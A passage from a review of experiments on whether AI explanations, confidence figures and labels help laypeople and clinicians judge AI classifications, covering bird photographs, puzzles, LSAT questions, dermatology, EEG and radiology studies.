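The person sees up to five of the top-ranked photographs with the chosen label, with boxes around the matched parts. The boxes are faithful because these matches determine the ranking. They are only partly human-aligned because, although anyone can judge whether two wings look alike, the network selects which parts to compare, and some of them are background. When Nguyen and colleagues made one version use five body parts that bird guides recommend, such as the beak and tail, its accuracy fell from 83.3 to about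 81.5 percent.

About 60 people took part in each condition of each task. Each judged 30 photographs, saying whether the AI's label was right. The researchers picked equal numbers of right and wrong labels. Everyone saw the AI's confidence as well as its label, and a comparison group saw nothing else. All the classifiers used ResNet-50, an image network that is now outdated. Nguyen and colleagues built two versions of the matching method, A and B in this table:

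| Explanation | Correct, familiar objects | Correct, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs, chosen without matching parts | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| Version A, boxes shown | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Version A, boxes hidden | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| Version B, boxes shown | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| Version B, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% |

Every group that saw an explanation did worse than the group without one on familiar objects, but both groups that saw explanations with boxes did better on birds. The clearest comparison is between explanations with and without boxes, because they were otherwise identical. The boxes added 3.5 to 4 points on birds and made no significant difference on familiar objects. Comparisons with the group that saw no explanation are less certain, because that group judged a different classifier's labels on a different set of photographs.

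The boxes seem to have made people more sceptical of the bird labels in general. With version B, people rejected 53.5 percent of wrong labels and 14.0 percent of right ones, compared with 41.2 percent and 10.1 percent for people without an explanation. Those rates would raise accuracy on any group of birds where the AI is right less than about 76 percent of the time, and lower it elsewhere. The argument for explanations predicts this pattern, but anything that made people equally sceptical would produce it. The task was also easier than a birdwatcher's, because people could reject a wrong label without naming the right species.

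Similar photographs chosen by comparing whole images, without matching parts, had the opposite effect. People who saw them rejected only 33.2 percent of wrong labels. A search for similar photographs will usually find some even when the label is wrong. In one case, both kinds of classifier mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw photographs chosen by whole-image similarity accepted the label, and all three who saw matched parts rejected it.

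### Leaving the uncertain photographs to people

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a setup in which the AI's label stood when its confidence was high, and people judged only the remaining photographs. For the matching classifiers, confidence was the share of the top 20 photographs that carried the chosen label, so people judged the cases where those 20 were split among labels.

On familiar objects, dividing the work raised accuracy across all photographs from 86.1 to 88.6 percent without explanations, and from 85.4 to 87.9 percent with version B. The gain was 2.5 points either way, so it came from dividing the work, not from the explanation. On birds, people added 0.8 points with version B and 0.1 points without an explanation. But version B was a slightly weaker classifier on its own, and even with people it reached 86.3 percent, below the 87.4 percent the ordinary classifier achieved alone.

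The explanation therefore helped most where people lacked knowledge and the AI was unsure, but based on these figures, a hospital would still choose the system without explanations. The AI decides most of the cases, so a small loss in its own accuracy can cancel the benefit of a better explanation.

### Digits and reviews that confuse the AI

*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that varied the AI's uncertainty separately from how hard the case was for people. In the first, 659 people each identified one handwritten digit, and in the second, 665 others each judged whether one review was good, average or bad.

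The researchers measured the AI's uncertainty by running the network 100 times with random parts switched off and calculating the entropy of its answers. To measure human difficulty, they first showed the cases to 30 people and counted a digit as hard if at most 40 percent of them recognised it. Some of the hard digits were truly borderline, such as a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9.

Everyone saw the AI's label. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw one of three kinds, which Cau and colleagues named after styles of logical reasoning:

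- Inductive explanations showed three similar cases and left people to work out what they had in common.
- Abductive explanations highlighted the pixels or words that had influenced the model, and people had to work out why.
- Deductive explanations stated the reasons, in sentences for digits and as a weighted list of words for reviews.

For digits, the effect on accuracy depended on how sure the AI was. The published regression gives the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Relative to people who saw only the label, each explanation multiplied those odds as follows:

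| Explanation | AI uncertain | AI certain |
|---|---|---|
| Similar digits | 2.9 | 0.22 |
| Highlighted pixels | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| Written reasons | 2.2 | 0.31 |

The two explanations in more familiar terms helped when the AI was uncertain, as the argument requires, but these benefits were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Only the two harmful effects, from similar digits and written reasons when the AI was certain, remained significant. The harm from similar digits came mainly from cases where the AI was certain and wrong. Such cases are rare in practice because this network was about 99 percent accurate, but the researchers made half the labels wrong in the experiment.

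The study also paired each kind of explanation with a different set of digits, with only four digits per set at each level of AI uncertainty. A single odd-looking digit could therefore account for much of an apparent difference between explanations.

For reviews, none of the three kinds of explanation changed people's accuracy at either level of uncertainty. When the AI was uncertain, however, all three made people agree with it more often than the label alone did. The explanations therefore persuaded people without making them more accurate, in the cases where they had most reason to doubt the AI.

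The screen did not show the AI's uncertainty, and participants with explanations recognised it in only about 22 percent of the uncertain cases. They were also poor judges of their own uncertainty. Only 34.5 percent of those who saw a hard digit and 14.0 percent of those who saw a hard review said they were not very confident. This weakens the argument's first premise, that the person is undecided in a borderline case. People may disagree about a review while each of them feels sure, and a person who feels sure has little reason to study an explanation.

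Cau and colleagues found that participants did much better on cases that were easy for humans. Their design varied this difficulty, but they did not analyse whether explanations helped more on the hard cases.

### Share prices and the AI's stated confidence

*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, by the same team (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues), used a task that is hard for everyone. It asked 184 people with little or no trading experience to decide whether to buy or sell shares. The AI predicted whether the price would be higher in a week and displayed its confidence, which was 12 to 55 percent in the uncertain cases and 75 to 90 percent in the confident ones.

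There were again three kinds of explanation: a table of three similar days, a table coloured by feature weights, and an if-then rule. When the AI was confident, people were right 43.0 percent of the time with similar days, 52.5 percent with feature weights and 50.5 percent with the rule. When the AI was uncertain, people did best without any explanation, at 52.4 percent. Based on the published coefficients, their accuracy in the uncertain cases was only about 40 percent with the weights or the rule, but these differences were not statistically significant.

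Cau and colleagues conclude that software should withhold explanations when its confidence is low. This contradicts the argument for explanations in borderline cases, but their evidence is weak. The researchers balanced right and wrong predictions at each level of confidence, so the AI was right about half the time even when its stated confidence was 90 percent. The best group's accuracy was barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The experiment shows how people react to a confidence figure that carries no information, but it can't show how they would use a calibrated one.

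Share prices may also be a poor test of any explanation, because the charts and indicators may contain little information about next week's price.

### Explaining the case or explaining the model

An explanation can describe one prediction or summarise how the model behaves in general. Cau and Spano (2025) compared the two in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* by reanalysing two earlier experiments, one on loan applications and one on job applications. The 242 participants saw the AI's label, its confidence and an explanation. Some saw how much each feature of the application had counted, and others saw rules or a summary of the model's behaviour.

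When the AI was right, people were more likely to be right if they saw explanations of the individual case. The regression coefficients imply that their accuracy rose from about 49 to 59 percent when the AI's confidence was low and from 73 to 81 percent when it was high. Cau and Spano found no sign that the benefit depended on confidence (p = 0.73). They included only cases where the AI was right, so higher accuracy here means that people agreed with the AI more often.

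They then looked at the 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, where an explanation could help most. The effect depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Explanations of the individual case reduced overreliance among people who scored low on this trait but increased it among people who scored high (p = 0.041 for the difference between the two effects). The article is inconsistent about how often people copied the AI's mistakes. Its text gives rates of 11 to 28 percent, while its coefficients imply 62 to 81 percent, but the direction of the effects is the same in both.

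The finding about personality rests on few decisions and needs to be replicated before anyone designs software around it. But it fits the earlier think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, in which people who were unsure looked for faults in an explanation and accepted the label if they found none. Careful readers may be easier to persuade when an explanation is plausible but wrong. Cau and Spano left out the conditions without explanations, so their analysis can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than the label and confidence alone.

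### Examples from several possible classes

If people accept wrong labels because they see similar photographs of one species, the software could show other candidates too. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the bird photographs. For each of the five species the AI considers most likely, their method shows the training photograph most similar to the new one, instead of showing five photographs of the top species.

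In a study with 60 people, showing examples from more than one likely class raised accuracy at accepting or rejecting the AI's label from 54.6 to 64.6 percent. A person who sees a Caspian tern beside an elegant tern can look for the differences between them, whereas five Caspian terns only confirm that the bird looks like a tern. The approach is similar to Fok and Weld's suggestion to draw the shortest path to every exit of a maze.

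The ten-point gain is relative to showing examples from a single species, not to showing the label alone. In the earlier bird experiment, people who saw only the label and its confidence were right 65.5 percent of the time, about the same as people who saw the better explanation in this experiment. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the similarity suggests that part of the gain came from removing a misleading explanation.

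Five photographs from five species also show people the AI's candidate labels. A plain list of those five names might have helped as much as the pictures. To test this, researchers would have to compare the photographs with the list, and the list with a single label. For a mole with only two possible labels, a list of both would give no more information than the word "uncertain", so any benefit would have to come from the pictures.

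Nguyen, Chen and colleagues also trained a second network to compare the new photograph with the same kind of examples, one from each likely species. Combining its output with the original classifier's raised the AI's own accuracy from 85.8 to 88.6 percent. Examples that help a person check an uncertain label can therefore sometimes be used to improve the label before the person sees it.

### A probability instead of an explanation

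The simplest alternative to an explanation is a number showing how likely each answer is. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. One hundred students, in five groups of 20, worked on ten puzzles each. The researchers chose hard puzzles and arranged for the AI to be right on six of the ten.

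Students who worked alone were right 24.6 percent of the time. All four kinds of AI support raised this to between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, and none did significantly better than the AI's answer alone. The kinds of support seemed to differ more when the AI was wrong. In those cases, students who read a fluent explanation from a language model rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for students who saw probabilities. The difference in this rate across the four kinds of support was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

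The gap may be due to the different models used rather than the format. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model since superseded, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. The two groups therefore saw different mistakes and information of different quality. DCNet often spread its probability over several options, which gave students a visible sign of uncertainty.

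Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5 percent, compared with the 60.5 percent that the same students achieved when they could see the probabilities. This is the same division of labour as in the bird study. The researchers calculated the result afterwards from existing answers, so it is a benchmark rather than a test of such a system.

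In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

In that study, when students disagreed with the AI, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time, while the most confident switched 35.9 percent of the time. In the disagreements where the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers was 33.7 percent both before and after the explanation, so the explanation did not make students better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

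The result was very different for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks people to analyse short written arguments. Eighty students answered ten questions each with help from GPT-5, which was again right on six:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
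| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw GPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones, so they were not simply trusting it more. They were also the only group to score above GPT-5's 60 percent, so this is a case of complementary performance in an experiment with a proper label-only condition.

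Fok and Weld's idea of verifiability offers one explanation. A reader can check each step of a written argument against the passage, whereas a student has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. Plain language can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations were also in plain language and helped much less. Probabilities can help people identify borderline cases only if they are lower when the model is likely to be wrong. GPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which is probably why its probabilities failed to help.

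Each group had only 20 students, and the article reports the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one may be a misprint. The researchers chose questions by difficulty and by whether the AI was right, not by how close its probabilities were. LSAT questions also have definite answers, so the result may not apply to vague categories.

### Saying "I don't know"

Giving no advice is the alternative that software designers are least likely to consider. In a borderline case, the best decision may be to postpone the diagnosis and take a biopsy or ask a colleague. Advice that makes a doctor feel ready to decide could prevent this.

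In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI advice has this effect. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first three rows of this table, participants had nothing to gain or lose. In the last two, they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

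| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First, with a live AI | 36% | 6% |
| Second, with recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| Fifth, AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| Fourth, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people with access to the AI chose whether to consult it. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically, and the effect was about the same. In the third experiment, which also asked people how confident they were, people declined less often overall, but the rate dropped just as sharply, from 17 to 1 percent when no money was at stake. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

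The advice turned "I don't know" into wrong guesses, and it must also have led some people to abandon answers that they knew or could have worked out. Without money at stake, people answered 27.5 percent of questions correctly without an AI and 9.2 percent with one.

Since the AI was wrong by design, these figures don't measure how much harm AI advice does in general. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, where the AI was right 60 percent of the time, people with advice did far better than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right. The film questions were hard because people had forgotten or never noticed a detail, not because the answer was ambiguous. The experiments also did not vary explanations, so they don't show whether seeing the AI's reasons would make people more or less willing to withhold an answer.

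In this experiment, people followed the AI even though its errors were engineered to make following it a mistake. If an AI is usually right, a person who stops saying "I don't know" and follows it may be sensible. A borderline label is less reliable than that AI's answers but more reliable than the engineered errors, and a doctor who sees only the label can't tell it from a reliable one.

A financial penalty for wrong answers helped a little in the fourth and fifth experiments. People with AI advice declined to answer more often and gave more correct answers, but they still did much worse than people without AI. In the fifth experiment, people with AI advice and money at stake answered 14 percent of the questions correctly and declined 7 percent, for an average loss of about 6.5 cents per question. People without AI answered 27 percent correctly, declined 39 percent and lost less than 1 cent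 per question.

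## Tests with doctors reading scans and skin images

Most participants in the experiments so far were laypeople. Chen and colleagues' proof suggests that explanations help only people who already have relevant knowledge, so doctors should be more likely to benefit. Two melanoma studies by one research group test this argument most closely, using software that gives explanations in the terms dermatologists themselves use.

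### From a photograph to named features

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that tells melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles) in dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. The classifier looks for features on a fixed list and infers the diagnosis from those it finds. Ten of the features suggest melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and eight suggest a nevus, such as a single pattern in a single colour.

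To train it, fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of biopsied lesions from the HAM10000 collection. They already knew each diagnosis. Their job was to choose the features that justified it and outline them on the image. The finished system handles a new image in four steps:

1. A neural network scores each feature on the list.
2. If it detects at least two melanoma features, the system answers "melanoma", and otherwise "nevus". A checklist that dermatologists already use has a similar rule.
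3. The system names the features it found and draws an outline around the area that most influenced the score.
4. It describes the evidence for a feature as strong if the calibrated score is above 0.7, and as weaker if it is not.

The outlines come from a saliency map, but training pushes the map towards the places where dermatologists would look. The network minimises *L* = *L*_C + 10*L*_A, where *L*_C penalises wrong feature predictions and *L*_A penalises looking in the wrong place. For one feature in one image, the second penalty is

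1 − 2*AH* / (*A* + *H*)

Here *A* is the network's map, *H* is the area the dermatologists outlined, and *AH* is their overlap. If *A* and *H* each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the penalty is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. The penalty is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap.

Because the system names the feature, dermatologists don't have to guess what the model detected inside the outline. The named features also determine the label, so the explanation is faithful in that respect. The system can't use patterns that dermatologists can't name, but this did not make it less accurate. Its balanced accuracy was 81 percent, compared with 80 percent for the same kind of network trained only on diagnoses.

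The two-feature rule shows how such an explanation could help in a borderline case. Suppose the network counts a feature as present when its score is above 0.5, and it scores grey patterns at 0.9 and black dots at 0.52. It labels the image "melanoma", but would have labelled it "nevus" if the score for black dots had been 0.48. The doctor can then check by eye whether there are black dots near the edge.

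The display wasn't well designed for this, however. It outlined only the features that scored above 0.7, or the highest-scoring one if none did, so it would have outlined the grey patterns and not the doubtful dots. The system also classed a prediction as certain whenever the evidence for one feature was strong, even though "melanoma" requires two features, so it would have classed its prediction for this mole as certain.

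### Trust rose and accuracy barely moved

In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, diagnosed 15 images each. They did this first unaided, then with the label, and finally with the label and the explanation, with at least two weeks between rounds. Half the lesions were melanomas. Average balanced accuracy was 66.2 percent unaided, 72.3 percent with the label and 73.2 percent with the label and the explanation. Only the first improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for the second).

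| Measure | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10), AI certain | 7.54 | 7.82 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, AI uncertain | 7.47 | 7.69 |
| Trust in the AI's decision (1 to 10), AI certain | 6.74 | 6.95 |
| Trust in the AI's decision, AI uncertain | 6.67 | 6.96 |

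Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations raised confidence by 12 percent and trust by 18 percent, both highly significant. The average scores in the table rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3 to 4 percent. The 12 and 18 percent figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. Averaging this way exaggerates the rise, because a change from 2 to 4 counts as a 100 percent gain but a change from 4 to 2 counts as only a 50 percent loss.

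Clinicians' trust scores for the AI were just as high when the explanation screen showed a warning that the evidence was weak as when the evidence was strong. They were slightly less confident in their own diagnosis in the uncertain cases (p = 0.039), so they may have noticed the warning without becoming more sceptical of the AI's label. These results are harder to interpret because the rule classed a system as "certain" based on one feature, so some labels near the decision boundary will have come without a warning.

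A rough estimate from the published rates suggests that explanations did not help clinicians tell right labels from wrong ones. If the AI was right 81 percent of the time, clinicians who saw only the label caught 37 percent of its errors and rejected about 20 percent of its correct labels. With explanations, they caught 32 percent and rejected about 18 percent. In both cases, the share of errors caught was a little under twice the share of correct labels rejected. It would have had to be more than four times as large for clinicians to do better than the AI.

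These figures suggest that the explanations mainly made clinicians more willing to agree with the AI. The rise in agreement was significant overall (p = 0.009), but not for the wrong labels alone (p = 0.126). If both changes are real, the explanations would lower accuracy in any group of cases where the AI is right less than about three quarters of the time, and borderline moles might well be such a group.

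Clinicians who knew dermoscopy best gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who said they rarely performed it were the most accurate group with the label alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added. This fits the idea that explanations help only people who understand the terms used, but the correlation is weak.

Even specialists often disagree about which features a lesion has. Chanda and colleagues compared the features that different clinicians chose for the same image, using a score that is 0 when two lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Two clinicians who name two features each and share one would score 0.5. On average, clinicians scored 0.28 with each other and 0.27 with the AI. Doctors can check a list of named features, but two doctors checking the same list may come to different conclusions.

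When clinicians and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the AI more if it gave reasons like their own. This did not hold for nevi. The AI's most common explanation for nevi was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that resembles a melanoma, because one annotator had used that term for most of them. Many clinicians disagreed with this explanation. Dermatologists use the term, but it hardly explains a diagnosis, since it restates that the lesion looks malignant but is harmless.

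The images were drawn at random from a collection that had excluded most uncertain diagnoses. All the lesions had worried dermatologists enough to biopsy, so they were harder to diagnose than everyday moles, but they weren't selected for being borderline. The system was uncertain in 496 of the 1,714 readings, and for those the article compares confidence and trust but not accuracy.

The scoring also gave no credit for excising a lesion when in doubt, which is a sensible response. Clinicians could answer "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", and the analysis treated the two nevus answers as the same. A clinician who answered "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma therefore counted as wrong, although the lesion would have been removed and examined.

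### A second study finds a small gain

The group's next study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement in accuracy. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, half of them melanomas, while software or a headset tracked their eyes. They saw the AI's label the first time, and the label with an explanation at least two weeks later. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

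Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why this study found a significant gain and the earlier one didn't:

- In the earlier study, clinicians also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. Now they only had to make a diagnosis.
- The new classifier was better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5 percent instead of 81.
- The new screen showed only the explanation that the AI was most confident about. The earlier one had shown all of them, including doubtful ones, which may have confused people.

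The last reason is the most interesting for designers of explanations because it implies that showing less can help more. But the 2024 article describes its screen somewhat differently. The screen showed separate explanations only for features above the 0.7 threshold, unless no feature was above it. For a borderline mole, leaving out the doubtful features may also remove information that would warn the doctor. The feature the AI is most confident about is more likely to be correct, but it also best supports the AI's label.

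The two studies found gains of 0.9 and 2.8 percentage points, but these could be noisy measurements of the same small benefit. By a rough calculation from the published p-values, two equally effective systems would show a difference at least this large about one time in five.

The 2.8-point gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. It was 3.2 points among the dermatologists who took part online. Among the 25 who wore a tracking device on site, it was 2.3 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the same lesions again. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely, because studies show that radiologists remember few of the images they have read. They acknowledge that dermatologists may have been more attentive in one phase than in the other.

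The researchers had changed the classifier in a way that also affects the faithfulness of its explanations. They gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features so that it could learn from images without annotations. The diagnosis no longer had to follow from counting features. The two outputs share most of the network, so they are probably related, but an explanation could now include a melanoma feature that had contributed little to the diagnosis.

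With explanations, the dermatologists were 82.7 percent accurate, still below the AI's 86.5 percent on its full test set. The AI's accuracy could have been different on the 48 images used in the study, and it fell to 76.9 percent on images from a clinic that had supplied no training data.

This study did measure each lesion's difficulty, using the entropy of the dermatologists' diagnoses. With the label alone, they looked at more points on the screen for lesions they disagreed about, though the correlation was only 0.14. With explanations, there was no correlation in the pooled data (0.01) but a weak one in each of the two groups separately (0.13 in both). They also looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation.

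The main text does not report whether accuracy improved more for the difficult lesions. The argument depends on this comparison, which someone could make using the diagnoses the researchers have released. The result would be imprecise, because there were only 48 lesions and few of them will have split the dermatologists evenly.

### An ambiguous category tested on clear examples

Seizures are a better example of a category without a clear boundary. Doctors look for them in critically ill patients using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Many recordings show patterns that resemble a seizure without clearly being one. The ictal-interictal-injury continuum hypothesis holds that these patterns and seizures lie along a spectrum.

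Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, trained a model to sort recordings into six classes: seizures, four other named patterns, and everything else. For the correct answer, they used the label that most raters had chosen, but any two raters gave the same label only 52 percent of the time.

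The model explains its answer by comparing the recording with prototypes, real recordings it has learned to use as reference cases. It measures how similar the new recording is to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by how strongly that prototype is associated with each class, and adds up the results to get a score for every class. Because this calculation produces the label, the examples on the screen faithfully reflect how the model reached it, though a person may not see how they resemble the new recording.

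Some of the prototypes belong to two classes, such as those for recordings halfway between a seizure and a pattern of regular discharges on one side of the brain. Showing the doctor a known example of the same ambiguity is an unusually direct way to explain a borderline case, and it avoids forcing the new recording into one class.

Eight medical professionals then classified 100 recordings with and without the AI's help, in two sessions two weeks apart. Half used the AI in the first session and half in the second, so practice can't explain the result as it might in the melanoma studies. Their accuracy was 47 percent without the AI and 71 percent with it, and all eight improved significantly. They also took longer with the AI, 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

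The improvement is the largest in any of these studies, but it provides little evidence about borderline cases because Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which the experts strongly agreed. That gave them reliable answers to score against, but it removed the ambiguous recordings for which they had designed the two-class prototypes. The eight participants were also not EEG specialists and had received only basic training materials on the patterns, so any competent advice could have helped them a lot.

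The study also had no condition that showed users only the model's label. The screen showed a similar prototype next to a bar chart of the model's probabilities for each class, and a user could have reached 71 percent by following the chart. The results therefore don't show how much the prototypes contributed.

### Marking the place on a scan

When a study also tests the AI's label without an explanation, the label usually accounts for most of the benefit. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a saliency map. SmoothGrad, the method that produced the map, reduces noise by averaging the maps for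 many slightly altered copies of an image. The map's 0.8-point gain was not significant and amounts to one more correct scan for every five surgeons.

The neurosurgeons saw the three conditions in a fixed order, which gave the last condition an advantage, yet it added almost nothing. The experiment did not compare the saliency map with an explanation in more familiar terms, and its results are not broken down by how uncertain the scans were.

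*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), a study of head CT scans, reached a more favourable conclusion about annotating images. In the study, 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from ten countries judged whether patients had bleeding inside the skull. Each read 50 cases three times, in random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan.

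Participants rejected correct advice mostly when they were very uncertain, and this hurt their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. The annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice. The annotations also improved performance and confidence, especially in cases with bleeding, which were more difficult. Of the medical studies, this one comes closest to showing that explanations help more when the case is hard.

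The benefit appeared in the cases with bleeding, as Fok and Weld's idea of verifiability would predict. This may be because a small haemorrhage is difficult to find but much easier to confirm once someone has pointed to it, while a scan without bleeding has nothing to mark. But whether a patient has a haemorrhage has a definite answer, and these cases are difficult only because the bleeding is easy to miss. Marking a spot would help less with a lesion that doctors can see but can't classify.

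It is also unclear how much the annotations helped beyond the label alone. The fall in underreliance must be relative to advice without annotations, because people who get no advice can't reject it. Gaube and colleagues don't say in their abstract whether performance improved relative to the label alone or to working without advice.

The conclusion that underreliance does more damage depends partly on how accurate the AI is, because a more accurate AI gives doctors more chances to reject a correct label and fewer chances to accept a wrong one. As in the earlier calculation, an explanation that makes doctors more willing to agree with the AI could improve their decisions overall but worsen them near the decision boundary.

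In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's opinion and then made a final decision, in six settings that included knee MRI and heart recordings. The advice raised accuracy by just 2 percentage points. Participants ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and ignoring correct advice was also more harmful.

Highlighting can also work better than showing similar cases. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024), 220 physicians, most of them radiologists, reviewed chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw a local explanation, which marked the relevant area of the X-ray, and others saw a prototype explanation, which compared the X-ray with an earlier patient's image. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8 percent with the marked area and 85.3 percent with the comparison. When the advice was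 wrong, accuracy was 23.6 and 26.1 percent, respectively.

The comparison with a past patient did not do better than the marked area, although it might have been expected to under the argument for human-aligned explanations, since doctors learn from cases. But a marked area on an X-ray is often human-aligned too, because a radiologist can look there and see whether the abnormality is present. Doctors also spent less time considering the advice when it came with a marked area, and they accepted it more readily whether or not it was right. The experiment compared the two explanations only with each other, so it did not show how either would have done against the label alone.

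### Explanations of wrong advice

In Prinster and colleagues' study, roughly three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation the physicians saw. If explanations let doctors check an AI's answer, they should help most in these cases.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which are easily confused and can occur together. Some of the advice came from an ordinary AI model and some from the biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas on the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

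Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The results with advice were:

| Advice | Change in accuracy, label only | Change in accuracy, label and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, and the difference was not significant. They highlighted parts of the X-ray with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have revealed the flaw, but most clinicians did not draw that conclusion. In Müller and Klausing's study, laypeople similarly overlooked a repeated background in the railway images. The clinicians had the relevant medical knowledge and the cases were real patients, so expertise alone doesn't seem to protect against the problem.

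Named features might expose an AI's errors better than heatmaps, which reflect the model's internal workings. *Proto-Caps* reports a small test of this idea, in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules (spots on a scan that may be cancerous). They saw either the AI's prediction alone, the prediction with scores for familiar attributes of the nodule, or the prediction with the scores and example images of each attribute. The radiologists said that the attributes matched their diagnostic criteria and were a useful guide.

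The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. The design is close to ideal for the question, with human-aligned explanations, expert readers and a label-only condition, but six readers are too few to estimate the size of either effect. Still, the pattern matches the 2024 melanoma study, in which explanations in dermatologists' own terms were associated with more agreement with the AI, whether or not it was right.

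The named attributes may often have been correct even when the diagnosis was wrong, since a benign nodule can have an irregular edge. Fok and Weld described this "plausible but wrong" problem, which should be most common in borderline cases because they have features of both classes.

Ud Din and colleagues also describe a study in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using increasingly detailed explanations. As the detail increased, the clinicians understood the explanations less well and made less accurate diagnoses, but their trust did not change.

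### Skin disease in primary care

The most recent large experiment conflicts with the second melanoma study. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 laypeople, who judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians, who listed the possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026.

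HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap, or a plain-language explanation from a large language model. The study therefore compares both families of explanation with a label shown alongside the AI's confidence, so any benefit from an explanation had to go beyond that of a direct signal of uncertainty.

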